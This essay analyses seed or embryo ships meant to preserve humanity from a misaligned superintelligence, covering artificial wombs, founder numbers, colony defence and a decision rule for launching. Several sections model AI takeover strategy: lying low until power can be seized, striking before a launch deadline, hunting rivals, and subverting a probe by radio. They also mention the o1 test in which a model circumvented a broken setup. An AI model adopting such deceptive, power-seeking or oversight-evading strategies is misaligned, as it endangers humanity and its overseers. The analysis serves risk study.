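An embryo ship reaches its star with a few hundred tonnes of equipment and nobody awake. Its machines have to find ore and ice, build a habitat and a power supply, gestate the embryos, and feed and teach the children for about twenty years. During those years they also have to expand the colony's industry until it can replace whatever wears out, and prepare for the AI's arrival. A living crew needs no artificial wombs and has adults from the first day, but it has to do everything else.

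### Finding materials and building a home

Asteroids, comets and planets differ in what they contain and in how easily a machine could mine them (Hein and Baxter, *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, 2018). Heating crushed rock until the grains stick together works almost anywhere, but it makes weak parts. Pure metals and alloys are stronger, but each needs its own process. If the materials at the destination are unknown at launch, the ship must either carry many kinds of equipment or make thick, heavy buildings from the weaker material.

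The machines also have to build more machines. Engineers have made robots that copy themselves, but only from ready-made parts. A seed could bring the parts that are hardest to make, such as computer chips, and make frames, pipes and mirrors after arrival. But if it brought chips for 1,000 robots, it could not have more than 1,000 robots until it could make chips itself.

An earlier proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), has AI probes build the colony before any people arrive. The builders could leave before anyone had a working artificial womb, but sending the embryos later wouldn't make the first pregnancies start any sooner. If building takes ten years, embryos that travel with the builders must wait ten years after arrival, and embryos that follow ten years behind at the same speed arrive when the colony is finished, so the pregnancies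 start in the same year either way.

### Artificial wombs

Doctors count a human pregnancy as 40 weeks, starting about two weeks before fertilisation. Laboratories can grow an embryo until about week 4, and hospitals can save some babies born at week 22. Nobody can keep an embryo or fetus developing outside the womb for the 18 weeks in between.

At the early end, *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems* (Liu, Zhang and He, 2026) reports that researchers have grown human embryos in a dish until 14 days after fertilisation, with 23% surviving in one of the better systems. Researchers stop at 14 days because of an ethical rule, so the embryos may be able to survive longer. Monkey embryos have reached day 25, by which time the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord had closed. If human embryos could do as well, the gap would shrink by about 11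 days.

For the later part of pregnancy, researchers put unborn lambs into bags of warm fluid and connect the umbilical cord to a device that adds oxygen to the blood. A team in Philadelphia kept lambs alive this way for up to 28 days. Those lambs had more mature brains than the babies the device is meant for, so Peers de Nieuwburgh, Dave and colleagues (2024) used younger lambs in *Assessment of extremely premature lambs supported by the Extrauterine Environment*. Theirs were 90 to 95 days into gestation, comparable to human babies at 23 to 25 weeks. A sheep's pregnancy lasts about 147 days, so even these lambs had spent more than 60% of a normal pregnancy inside their mothers.

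The results vary a good deal between laboratories. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* (De Bie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems. A team working in Japan and Australia supported lambs of about 650 grams for 14 days, but the lambs' lungs, livers and kidneys were underweight, and one of the seven had brain damage. In Toronto, researchers began with 127 piglets and got 12 onto the system, where they lived for a little over a day on average.

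A team in Barcelona has since reported better results. According to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026), its lambs regularly survived for 14 days, and for 21 at most. One, Gaia, was healthy and developing normally more than a year later. This is encouraging because De Bie and colleagues had found no long-term data on brain development, but it is evidence from only one animal. Hospital Clínic Barcelona's *The BCNatal fetaLife project for the most extremely premature babies* gives 2028–2029 as the date for a first human study, if the project gets the funding.

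None of these teams is trying to replace a whole pregnancy. The leader of the Australian group told reporters that he hopes to give premature babies another three or four weeks, and that clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away (Xinhua, *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies*, 2026). Covering the missing 18 weeks is a different problem, because the tubes that connect a lamb's cord to the oxygen supply are about 3 to 4 mm wide and a human embryo at six weeks is only about 5 mm long. At that age the embryo gets what it needs through a placenta that is still growing into the wall of the womb, so an embryo ship would need an artificial wall. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* lists that connection among the main unsolved problems, along with the hormones and immune signals that pass through it.

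More must happen after arrival if the seed carries cells or data. In October 2026 a team at Tsinghua University grew a mouse embryo model from reprogrammed body cells, without egg or sperm. 科学网's *我国科学家成功构建出连续发育小鼠胚胎模型* (2026) reports that the model formed blood vessels and a rhythmically beating heart. It did not become a complete animal, and fewer models kept developing at each later stage.

### Growing up without adults

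Nobody has raised a child without adults, and trying would be unethical. Hein and Baxter rely instead on a thought experiment by a writer named Kemp, who imagined a group of infants growing up alone, inventing simple tools and perhaps a religion. The anthropologist Ian Tattersall told Kemp that such a group would die out, because the children would develop abnormally without the care that humans evolved to receive.

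Kemp's hopeful example is a group of deaf children in Nicaragua who created their own sign language in the 1970s and 1980s. It shows that children can invent a language if nobody gives them one they can use. But these children had families who looked after them and met at schools run by adults, and an embryo ship's children would have neither families nor adult-run schools.

Romanian orphanages provide better evidence. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) followed 136 children from institutions that gave them food and shelter but very little individual attention. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families. At four and a half, the children assigned to stay had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for the fostered group and 109 for local children raised by their own families. The children who moved to a foster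 family earliest gained the most.

So keeping children fed and warm is not enough. A machine might still do better than those orphanages, since it could give each child constant attention without shift changes or staff turnover. But no one knows whether an infant can form a normal attachment to a machine. The children would also need the microbes that babies normally pick up from their mothers and other people, and Hein and Baxter note that scientists don't fully understand how this happens.

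One reader of Centauri Dreams argued that engineers succeed by learning from failures, which here would be damaged children. Another thought later generations could correct the problems once there were adults to learn from. That is possible, but the first generation would have to become capable parents without ever having seen one.

### How many founders a colony needs

Published estimates of the smallest viable population range from about 100 to about 40,000. The anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated in 2014 that a voyage of five generations should start with 14,000 to 44,000 people, and recommended 40,000 to allow for disasters. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people could be enough, as long as everyone obeyed strict rules about who had children with whom and when. Smith's figure is safer for a free society, because Marin and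 Beluffi's depends on two hundred generations following those rules.

The main genetic danger is inbreeding. A randomly mating population with N parents loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation. With 50 parents, it loses 1% per generation and 18% over 20 generations. With 500, it loses 2% over the same period.

Frozen embryos largely remove this problem. A colony with 10,000 of them could start with 50 children and let later generations carry embryos from unrelated families, as long as the freezer kept working.

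Labour is harder to store. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that 110 people could survive on Mars without help, based on the hours they would need to make everything they used. His settlers were trained adults. If fifty children grew up and each couple had four children, the population would double about every 25 years and reach 5,000 after about 165 years. Until then, machines would have to do most of the work.

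### The time left before a pursuer arrives

A seed traveling at 0.1c with a 40-year head start reaches Proxima Centauri after 42.5 years, six years before a pursuer traveling at 0.5c. Braking uses up five of those six years.

The table shows the head start a braking seed would need to reach each stage before a non-braking pursuer arrives. It assumes that the machines take five years to build a habitat and that the first children have children of their own at 25.

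| Stage | Years after arrival | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0 | 39 years |
| Habitat ready, first pregnancies begin | 5 | 44 years |
| First births | 6 | 45 years |
| First children turn 20 | 26 | 65 years |
| Their children turn 20 | 51 | 90 years |

A faster seed helps only up to a point. At 0.3c, a 20-year head start leaves about nine years after arrival. Even a seed as fast as its pursuer would need a 31-year head start for its first children to reach 20 before the pursuer arrives, because braking takes five years and building and upbringing take 26.

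At these speeds, each extra light year to the destination gives the pursuer another eight years to catch up. With a 40-year head start, the seed arrives first only if its destination is less than five light years away. Only the three stars of Alpha Centauri, including Proxima, are that close.

The ship could save time by starting the pregnancies 20 years before arrival, so that the first children would be adults when it landed. It would then need living space, food and carers in flight. At about 100 tonnes per person, 50 children would add 5,000 tonnes to a ship that would otherwise weigh a few hundred. They would also need power throughout the flight, whereas the AI in the probe that Hein and Baxter designed runs on solar cells and stays off between the stars, as Centauri Dreams explains.

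A living crew would do better on this schedule, though it would need a far heavier ship. Someone who left at 20 would be 67 on arrival, but could have raised children and grandchildren on the way.

### The Founder probe

Hein and Baxter sort AI probes by task, and their description of one type, the "Founder", is their most complete account of what an embryo ship's machines would have to do. A Founder surveys and mines the star system, then designs and builds habitats in space or on a planet. It then grows people from embryos, or from stem cells and stored data, and has to raise the first generation to adulthood with no human help. The other types are the Explorer, which carries out a mission planned on Earth, the Philosopher, which plans its own research in places nobody has described to it, and the Ambassador, which talks to aliens.

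They argue that a Founder needs at least as much general intelligence as a Philosopher. Their measure, which comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, adds up an AI's success over many goals and environments:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

Here V is the AI's expected success, from 0 to 1, at goal g in environment μ. The other two terms set how much each environment and goal counts. Hein and Baxter conclude that a Founder's total must be at least as high as a Philosopher's, because a Founder has to do most of what a Philosopher does and much more, and a mistake with an air supply kills people.

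The Philosopher is a worrying choice to raise children. One proposed way to build it is as a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals, once it has proved that the change will earn it more reward. The proposal describes the safety of such systems as an open research question, and the people most anxious to launch a seed probe doubt that anyone will answer it in time.

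On an embryo ship, an AI would have taken control of the air, the food and every lesson before the first child was born. For at least fifteen years, none of the children could understand it well enough to correct it. If its goals were slightly wrong, nobody would be there to notice. One reader of Centauri Dreams worried that the AI might prefer its own digital world and cover the planet with computers before the people were ready to live there.

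The best argument for a Founder is that it need not be a superintelligence. Builders might reasonably trust a machine about as capable as a good engineer and a good teacher while fearing one that could outwit all of humanity. But they would have to trust it for decades without being able to intervene, while it controlled a growing industry that could build more computers for it.

### Whether narrower machines would do

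Crowl, Hunt and Hein, who proposed embryo ships in 2012, thought android parents could run on something simpler, an expert system (a program that follows rules written by specialists), if it also had "sophisticated natural language abilities". Hein and Baxter think this may be too optimistic.

Their formula allows for this. In one of their own examples, an AI that scores 0.2 on each of two goals has the same total as one that scores 0.4 on a single goal. The total therefore doesn't distinguish a single broad mind from a team of specialists. One program could run the mine, another the wombs and a third the school, and none would need to understand the whole colony or be able to change its own code.

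The difficulty lies in problems that no specialist expects. Suppose the colony meets 200 of them before its first children grow up, any of which could kill it. If the machines solve each one 99% of the time, the colony has a 13% chance of surviving them all. At 99.9%, it has an 82% chance. Engineers can reach that reliability for faults they have seen many times. But Hein and Baxter acknowledge that a pre-trained system fails when its surroundings stop resembling its training data, and a planet that nobody has visited will differ from that data in many ways.

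Narrow machines are much better suited to some of this work than to the rest. Power supplies, air filters and freezers work the same way around any star, and engineers could test them for decades before launch. Mining is less predictable. Raising children is the least suitable, because a child can ask anything, fall ill in unfamiliar ways and lie to the teacher.

Machines' language abilities have also developed differently from what Crowl and his colleagues expected. The machines that now have sophisticated language abilities are general-purpose models that also write software and plan experiments, and they come from the companies whose next models people fear. A seed could carry an older model, with fixed programming and no means of making more chips. People would have years of experience with it and know many of its faults. It is a more promising carer than an expert system or a Gödel machine,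 though nobody would know how it would behave after 20 years without supervision.

A few adults on board would make all this much easier, because they could switch off a faulty machine and the children would have human parents. Ten adults, at 100 tonnes each, would add 1,000 tonnes, roughly tripling or quadrupling the mass of the embryo ship. If hibernation worked, sending adults with the embryos would probably be the best design.

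### Defending the colony

A colony is easier to hit than a ship in flight, because its planet or moon follows an orbit the AI can predict years ahead. A one-kilogram probe at 0.5c would strike with the energy of about three million tonnes of TNT. If the settlers first saw the probe 100 au away, they would have about 14 hours before impact.

High speed also makes the probe vulnerable to dust. At 0.5c, a grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of about 3 kg of TNT. A direct attack would have to come from the Sun's direction, so the settlers could spread dust there in advance. A screen 1,000 km across with one such grain per square centimetre would weigh about 8,000 tonnes, and a needle-shaped probe with a front of one square centimetre would have a 63% chance of hitting a grain. Five times as much dust would raise the chance to over 99%, but there would still be about an even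 chance that at least one of a hundred probes got through. The settlers would also have to keep replacing the dust as it drifted away.

A screen would not stop a probe that brakes, lands on a distant comet and starts to build. Watching for such probes might take a hundred telescopes or more, and the settlers would have to destroy each one before it multiplied. A six-year-old colony would have little more than infants and a few machines, so the infants' carers would have to do the fighting.

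The AI could also attack by radio. A signal sent when the pursuer left would reach Proxima 44 years after the seed's launch, before a braking seed had arrived. The most likely target is the Founder. Hein and Baxter suggest sending a probe better software after launch, which makes sense for a science mission, but a seed that accepted updates could also accept them from the AI. An update would take more than four years to arrive, and the colony couldn't tell whether the people who seemed to have sent it were still in charge. It would be safer to build the ship so that it can't accept new programs, even though its software would then be decades behind the pursuer's.

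The older AI might not be able to hold off the newer one. Hein and Baxter, writing about probes that meet alien machines, argue that a weaker AI can't in general predict what a stronger one will do. Their argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The theorem applies only loosely here, because a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. A dust screen also works without predicting the enemy's plans, as long as the defender can predict its path. But the older AI would have to think of every method of attack, because the newer one needs to find only one that it missed.

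Matching a superintelligence would therefore probably take another superintelligence. A few dozen young people would have to make it safe, a problem that everyone on Earth had failed to solve, and with a pursuer six years away they would have less time than people on Earth had. Their one advantage would be that no rival company was hurrying them. If the AI spread slowly and its first probe was thousands of years away, they could spend centuries on the problem or decide never to build a superintelligence.

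## Whether a launch would provoke pursuit or hasten expansion

A launch might provoke the misaligned superintelligence to send a pursuer. Settlers who had decided never to build a superintelligence would be no danger to it, but it could not be sure of their decision from four light years away. Preparations for the launch might also lead it to attack the Earth sooner, and the ship's technology might help it spread. The crew could accept the risk of pursuit, but people who stayed behind would face the other dangers whether or not they had agreed to the launch.

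### An AI that is expanding anyway

If the AI wants as many resources as it can get, a launch changes very little, because the AI's probes would visit the seed's destination anyway. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, starts from the view that a powerful AI will tend towards extreme expansion unless its designers carefully prevent it. He suggests that accidents with such AIs could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

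Olson's geometry also shows how much the AI could lose to a seed. In his model, whoever reaches a place first owns everything in it. Suppose a colony D light years away built its own superintelligence, and this rival expanded at the same speed v as the AI but started T years later. For a rival so close to home, Olson's formulas simplify to give it a share of (1 − vT/D)/2 of everything the two could reach.

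If the AI and the rival start expanding at the same time, the rival gets half of the reachable region. If the rival is at Proxima Centauri and both expand at 0.5c, starting four years after the AI reduces the rival's share to 26%. A delay of 8.5 years leaves it with nothing, because the AI's probes arrive before it has begun. A seed travelling at 0.1c would take more than 42 years to get there, so it could threaten the AI's expansion only if that expansion began at least 34 years after the launch. Otherwise the AI would reach the destination first and would gain nothing from a separate pursuit.

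### Survivors who could build a rival

An AI that stayed on Earth would have more to fear from the seed, because the settlers could spend centuries at Proxima undisturbed. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, compares a superintelligence to a chess program, which takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. MIRI likewise thinks that a superintelligence with an easy way to get rid of all its rivals for good will probably use it, if only to stop people from building another superintelligence. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point with the question "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

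MIRI's argument depends on the word "easy". Finding a cold ship between the stars is much harder than finding people on Earth, but a chase would take so little energy that even a very small risk from the seed would justify trying. An AI that ran the Earth at today's level of energy use could power a ten-tonne probe with about 0.5% of one year's supply. If the AI expected to last a million years, that would be one part in 200 million of all the energy it would ever use. The chase would therefore be worthwhile if the seed's descendants had even a one in 100 million chance of building something that destroyed the AI, provided the probe was likely to succeed.

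This gives even an AI with modest aims a reason to pursue the seed, if it cares about the distant future. An AI that cared only about the next hundred years could ignore a colony that would take longer than that to become dangerous. It could also strengthen its defences at home, which would protect it against both the seed and unknown rivals.

### An AI that stops when it has enough

Some writers expect advanced AIs to leave most of space alone. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, cites studies in which people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. He defines diminishing returns strictly, as benefits that eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources, even the hundredth root, and logarithms meet this definition. For an AI with logarithmic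 returns, the last 125 billion stars in the Galaxy would be worth no more than the second star it acquired. Vallstrom also thinks that AIs subject to evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do.

His evidence comes mostly from people, who run out of ways to enjoy more wealth. But an AI built to prove theorems might prove twice as many with twice as many computers. Low returns also wouldn't prevent expansion unless it used more resources than it brought in. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a few hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to launch probes to billions of galaxies.

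Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives two further reasons to doubt that AIs would be content with few resources. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. And a lazy AI might find that the easiest course was to build a hard-working AI to serve it. As an example of persistence, he cites a test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and make it output the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want to claim other stars, since the model was only seeking the answer its testers had asked for.

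Even if Vallstrom is right, the crew could be in danger. He also notes that repeating an effort brings diminishing returns. If each pursuer independently had an even chance of finding the seed, five together would have a 97% chance. An AI with modest aims would therefore see little point in sending fifty, but it could catch the ship with far fewer.

### Sparing people cheaply, or for payment

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) is an open letter asking future AIs to let people live. It estimates that a space habitat needs about 10 tonnes of material per person. A habitat for all of humanity would weigh around 100 billion tonnes, less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system.

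Turchin thinks the danger is greatest while the AI is young and people can still switch it off. It would lose perhaps a billion times as much by being switched off as by doing without the atoms in human bodies, so it would kill mainly to remove a threat. He advises the AI to make itself indestructible instead, because an attempt at mass killing would stiffen resistance. Once it had settled half the Galaxy, people on Earth would neither endanger it nor own much that it needed. Sparing people would also let it change its mind later, since killing them all could not be undone. He puts the chance that a message presenting these arguments would make a dangerous AI safer at about 1%.

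Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not spare the Earth's sunlight just because it could easily do without it. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. People would survive only if the AI wanted them to. Even then it might not leave them the Earth, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total, which is roughly 200,000 times less than the sunlight falling on the planet.

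Whether a slight concern for people would be enough to spare them depends on how the AI values everything else. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would delay expansion by less than a month. About three galaxies a year drop out of reach, so a month's delay could lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. An AI that valued each star equally might not accept that loss for something it barely cared about. The loss would matter very little to an AI with Vallstrom's diminishing returns. That kind of AI is therefore the most likely to spare people, and also the least likely to need the Earth in the first place.

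People might hope to survive by trading with the superintelligence. Yudkowsky illustrates the usual argument for this, the law of comparative advantage, with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need 25 and 45 hours. Trade saves Freedonia only one hour, so if it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land, comparative advantage would give it no reason not to. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but many were sent to glue factories because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

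*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this to every use an AI might have for people, arguing that they are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the same website, accepts that there is a chance but says death is overwhelmingly more likely. Other people who take the danger seriously are less sure. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than 99%.

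A stranger proposal is to bribe the AI through simulations. Civilisations that built a safe superintelligence could simulate AIs that take over, and reward those that spared their makers. An AI that had just taken over could not tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it might spare people in case it was. Suppose half of all civilisations build a safe AI, and each of those runs two simulated takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has taken over has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. If it would get ten planets in the outside world for giving up one, it should accept, because the two-thirds chance of gaining ten outweighs the one-third chance of losing one for nothing.

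Critics object that the simulators would have to guess what the real AI was like from an astronomical number of possibilities, so almost all their offers would go to AIs that never existed. Defenders answer that the AI would have just as much trouble working out which details of its own world were plausible. The defenders may be right, but the bribe works only if someone somewhere has made a superintelligence safe and wants to give up planets for strangers, and planners have no evidence that anyone like that exists.

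### Whether fleeing would forfeit that mercy

These arguments give an AI reasons to tolerate people it can watch. A seed in flight takes none of the AI's matter or sunlight, so the AI gives up even less by sparing it than by sparing the Earth, but sparing it leaves a possible rival unsupervised. Turchin expresses the AI's choice as a sum in which the uses people might have, the rewards from anyone who is testing the AI, and any debts it feels it owes are weighed against the value of people's atoms and of permanently removing the risk they pose. A launch makes people less useful to the AI and increases the value of removing that risk.

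If the seed had a one in a billion chance of producing a rival that took half of the reachable region, the AI's expected loss would be about ten galaxies, far more than an offer of ten planets would make up for.

But the AI could remove the risk without killing anyone. It could catch the ship and bring the crew home, or send a probe to travel alongside and make sure they built nothing dangerous. An AI that had decided to spare people would probably prefer this, and the crew would then lose their freedom and some years of their lives.

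People on Earth would suffer only if the AI took the launch as proof that humans in general could not be trusted. A superintelligence should already know that some people would build a rival if they could, and one launch is weak evidence about the other eight billion. A young AI that understands people less well might react more harshly, and it is the kind most likely to observe the launch, because the seed has to leave before the takeover.

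Some people might offer to reveal the seed's course to the superintelligence in return for their lives. Turchin suggests a similar bargain, in which humanity offers not to destroy a mass of atoms equal to humanity's own, which it could do by, for instance, dropping an asteroid into the Sun. People could reveal the seed's course only if they knew it, which is another reason for the crew to choose it after leaving.

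### A launch date as a deadline

An AI that was not yet sure of winning would have good reason to wait. MIRI describes lying low until there is a chance to seize power as an obvious strategy that even relatively unintelligent people can manage. A scheduled launch could lead the AI to act sooner.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks today and a 90% chance if it waits two years, allowing for the risk that people discover it in the meantime. A seed is due to leave in one year. Let L be the share of its expected winnings that the AI would lose if the seed got away. Attacking before the launch is better for the AI only if 60% is more than 90% × (1 − L), so L must exceed one-third. If waiting would raise its chances only from 89% to 90%, L would only have to exceed about 1.1%.

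If the AI could easily overtake a ship later, L is close to zero, and the launch date would give the AI almost no reason to hurry. The AI would have a much stronger reason to hurry if a seed could escape and establish a rival, so launching a seed is more provocative the more likely it is to succeed.

An early attack would not necessarily be worse for humanity. If the AI judges its prospects correctly, anything that makes it attack before the best moment lowers its chance of winning, which falls from 90% to 60% in the example. A failed attack could still kill a great many people.

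The greater danger is that a launch provokes an AI that would otherwise never have attacked. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning, and peace is worth 65% as much to it as a successful takeover, so it keeps the peace. If the launch convinces it that people are preparing to shut it down, peace may be worth only 55%, and then it attacks. The AI is reacting to what it learns from the launch about human intentions. If a crash programme starts soon after researchers notice something odd, the AI can infer that they have noticed. It would learn much less from launches on a timetable fixed years in advance.

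One argument suggests that an attack between Earth and a Mars colony would be unavoidable. The delay in communication would cause the colony's culture to drift away from Earth's, and its technology would follow. Eventually neither planet would know what weapons the other had, but each would know that the other could destroy it without warning, so one of them would strike first.

The argument is overstated. Messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australia showed no wish to attack Britain. People could travel between the planets, inspect weapons and watch the same news. One side might be advanced enough to monitor the other. If there were settlements on the Moon and around Jupiter and Saturn, an attacker would also risk retaliation from them.

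A seed would lack most of these safeguards, because it would have deliberately cut its links with Earth and could not admit inspectors without revealing its location. But it would also be far too weak to attack the AI, and its industry would fall further behind the AI's every year. The AI would therefore be safer the longer it waited, and the pressure to strike first would be on the colony.

### A warning already on its way

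A radio message might have the opposite effect and make takeover less attractive. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes telling other civilisations that future signals from Earth may be dangerous. An AI could spread at the speed of light by transmitting a program that took over whoever ran it. Recipients who had heard the warning would refuse to run the program, so the AI would have to expand more slowly, by sending ships. At 90% of the speed of light, these would reach the Andromeda galaxy about 280,000 years after the warning, giving anyone there a long time to prepare.

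The post argues that an AI will accept more risk in a takeover if success would let it expand faster, so slowing its expansion should make it slightly more cautious. A generous estimate of this effect assumes willing receivers everywhere, so that the AI could gain the whole reachable region by sending signals but only 64% of it with probes coasting at 0.99c. An AI that would have risked a takeover on a 10% chance of success would need a chance of about 16% if it had to rely on those probes. If its probes kept topping up their speed, they would reach 97% of the region, and the AI would need only 10.3%. If there are no aliens, the AI could never have expanded by signal, so the warning would only take away its certainty.

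The message could also include a rule to treat an AI better if it has treated its makers well. That would give the AI a selfish reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. A seed's crew might even be useful to the AI as witnesses if they could report that it had treated people well.

One commenter thought that the warning would help only civilisations that can receive radio but have not yet built a superintelligence, and that this stage may last just a couple of centuries. Others feared drawing the attention of hostile aliens. The post answers that the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to harm us probably knows about us already. Another commenter thought that a warning might make the AI hurry, since every year of delay would give the recipients more time to prepare.

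Power is a problem too. With 100-metre dishes at both ends, each bit sent to Andromeda would take about as much energy as the world uses in a second. One supporter replied that an advanced civilisation would have larger receivers. With a receiving dish 1,000 km across, a one-megawatt transmitter could send about four bits a second, enough for a short warning, but only if the dish were pointed at us.

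The warning can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it, so it must be public, whereas a ship needs secrecy. The warning also conflicts with sending human genomes by radio. Senders would be advising recipients never to build anything from a message from Earth until they have checked who controls the planet, while also asking them to build a person from a genome. The senders could try to exempt their own message, but an AI could claim the same exemption for its message. They would probably have to choose between sending the warning and sending the genomes.

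### What the programme could hand to the AI

A seed programme could speed up the AI's expansion by developing technology that the AI would otherwise have to invent. An AI that started expanding ten years earlier would reach only about 30 more galaxies, out of some 20 billion. The effect on the crew would be greater, because each year the AI saved on building a fast ship would shorten their head start by a year.

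An embryo ship would need a factory that could run for decades without people, and that factory might be more dangerous than the ship's engine. An AI on Earth would need similar factories before it could do without human workers, and its dependence on those workers may be one of the last things protecting humanity. A programme that perfected such factories for the colony might therefore hasten the disaster it was meant to help humanity survive.

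A small seed programme using commercial equipment would probably add little to the work robotics companies are already doing on automated factories. That is much harder to argue for a programme large enough to launch a working embryo ship within a few decades, because it would have to be well ahead of industry. An archive or a radio message would not speed up this work, since neither needs a factory.

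JordanStone's warning that each colony is one more place to build a dangerous AI applies to a seed too. Some people reply that the risk depends on how many people work on AI, not on how many places they work in. That is right for a colony of fifty children, but after a few centuries there could be many thousands of settlers, and the number of places would matter as well, because a ban on superintelligence needs someone to enforce it. A report of a violation at Proxima would take more than four years to reach Earth, and police would take decades to arrive. Hardship might also push the settlers towards AI, as in Frank Herbert's novel *Destination: Void*, where the crew of a colony ship have to create an artificial mind to survive the voyage.

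### False alarms

A programme that waited for clear signs of a takeover would launch mostly in response to false alarms. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, the warning system detects 90% of takeovers in time, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, it would raise nine true alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly 85% of launches would follow a false alarm.

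The launch could be irreversible. A fusion ship with only enough propellant to reach 0.1c and stop at its destination could stop early, but it would then have none left to return. If the ship's software blocked new programs as protection against the AI, it would also block an order to turn back. The crew would have little reason to believe such an order anyway, since the AI could have sent it.

A false alarm could leave machines raising children far from a healthy Earth that would gladly have taken them in. The settlers might grow up believing that Earth had fallen and that any ship from it was a pursuer. If they later became powerful, a visit by human explorers could start a war. The first-strike argument would then apply to them much better than to Mars, because they would have rejected the visits, inspections and shared news that keep two worlds from fearing each other.

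The senders could agree on a secret code before launch to prove that later messages came from people. The code would help only as long as the AI could not find it or force someone to reveal it. The senders could also give the crew a telescope to look for signs of a takeover, such as a planet disappearing. A dimming Sun would be good evidence of one, but an AI could also control Earth while the Sun looked normal.

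The risk of a mistaken launch also grows with the number of groups able to launch. If five groups can each launch without permission, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one launches by mistake is 41%. A radio message is the easiest option for a group acting alone, because a private transmitter might be enough. Requiring several groups to agree would prevent most mistakes, but it would also delay a launch that might have to happen within weeks.

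### A rule for deciding

A planner can put these dangers into a single comparison. Let q be the chance of a takeover without a launch, and d how much a launch would raise that chance, whether through provocation, a deadline or useful technology. Let s be the chance that the seed survives a takeover, and w the value of its survival on a scale where an unharmed future for humanity is worth 1. Assume that a takeover leaves nothing of value on Earth, and that the seed adds nothing if there is no takeover.

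Without a launch, the expected value of the future is 1 − q. With one, it is 1 − q − d, plus (q + d)sw for the chance that the seed survives. The launch is worthwhile only if what it adds is more than what it takes away:

(q + d)sw > d

If q is 20%, s is 1 in 1,000 and w is 0.5, then d has to be less than about 1 in 10,000. A launch that raised the chance of a takeover from 20% to 20.01% would cancel its own benefit. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table shows the effect of changing one of them.

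| Assumptions | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| q = 20%, s = 0.1%, w = 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Seed ten times as likely to survive (s = 1%) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Takeover ten times less likely (q = 2%) | 1 in 100,000 |
| A small colony counts as much as an unharmed future (w = 1) | 1 in 5,000 |
| A small colony counts for a hundredth as much (w = 0.01) | 1 in 500,000 |

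The limit is lower if people on Earth might survive a takeover. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks it makes little difference to most people's plans whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. That chance matters a lot for a seed launch, because a seed saves humanity from extinction only when everyone else dies. If the chance is 25%, as he guesses, and a takeover that leaves survivors is otherwise nearly as bad, the limit in the first row falls to 1 in 40,000.

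No forecaster can tell whether a launch would raise the risk by more or less than the limit of 1 in 10,000, but planners can still compare types of seed. A small archive sent on a published timetable poses little threat to an AI and contains nothing useful for it to steal. A crash programme to build an embryo ship with self-replicating factories could plausibly raise the risk by far more than the limit.

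Whether a radio message is worth sending depends on whether d is positive or negative. If the message has a one in a billion chance of leading to a human revival, and the other inputs stay the same, a rise in risk of one in 10 billion is enough to cancel the benefit. But if *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* is right that a warning would make takeover slightly less likely, sending one is worthwhile even if nobody receives it.

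The rule leaves out the cost of the programme. With the inputs in the first row, a seed can add at most one part in 10,000 of the value of an unharmed future, even if the launch does no harm. Spending the same money on preventing a takeover would do twice as much good if it lowered the chance of one from 20% to 19.98%.
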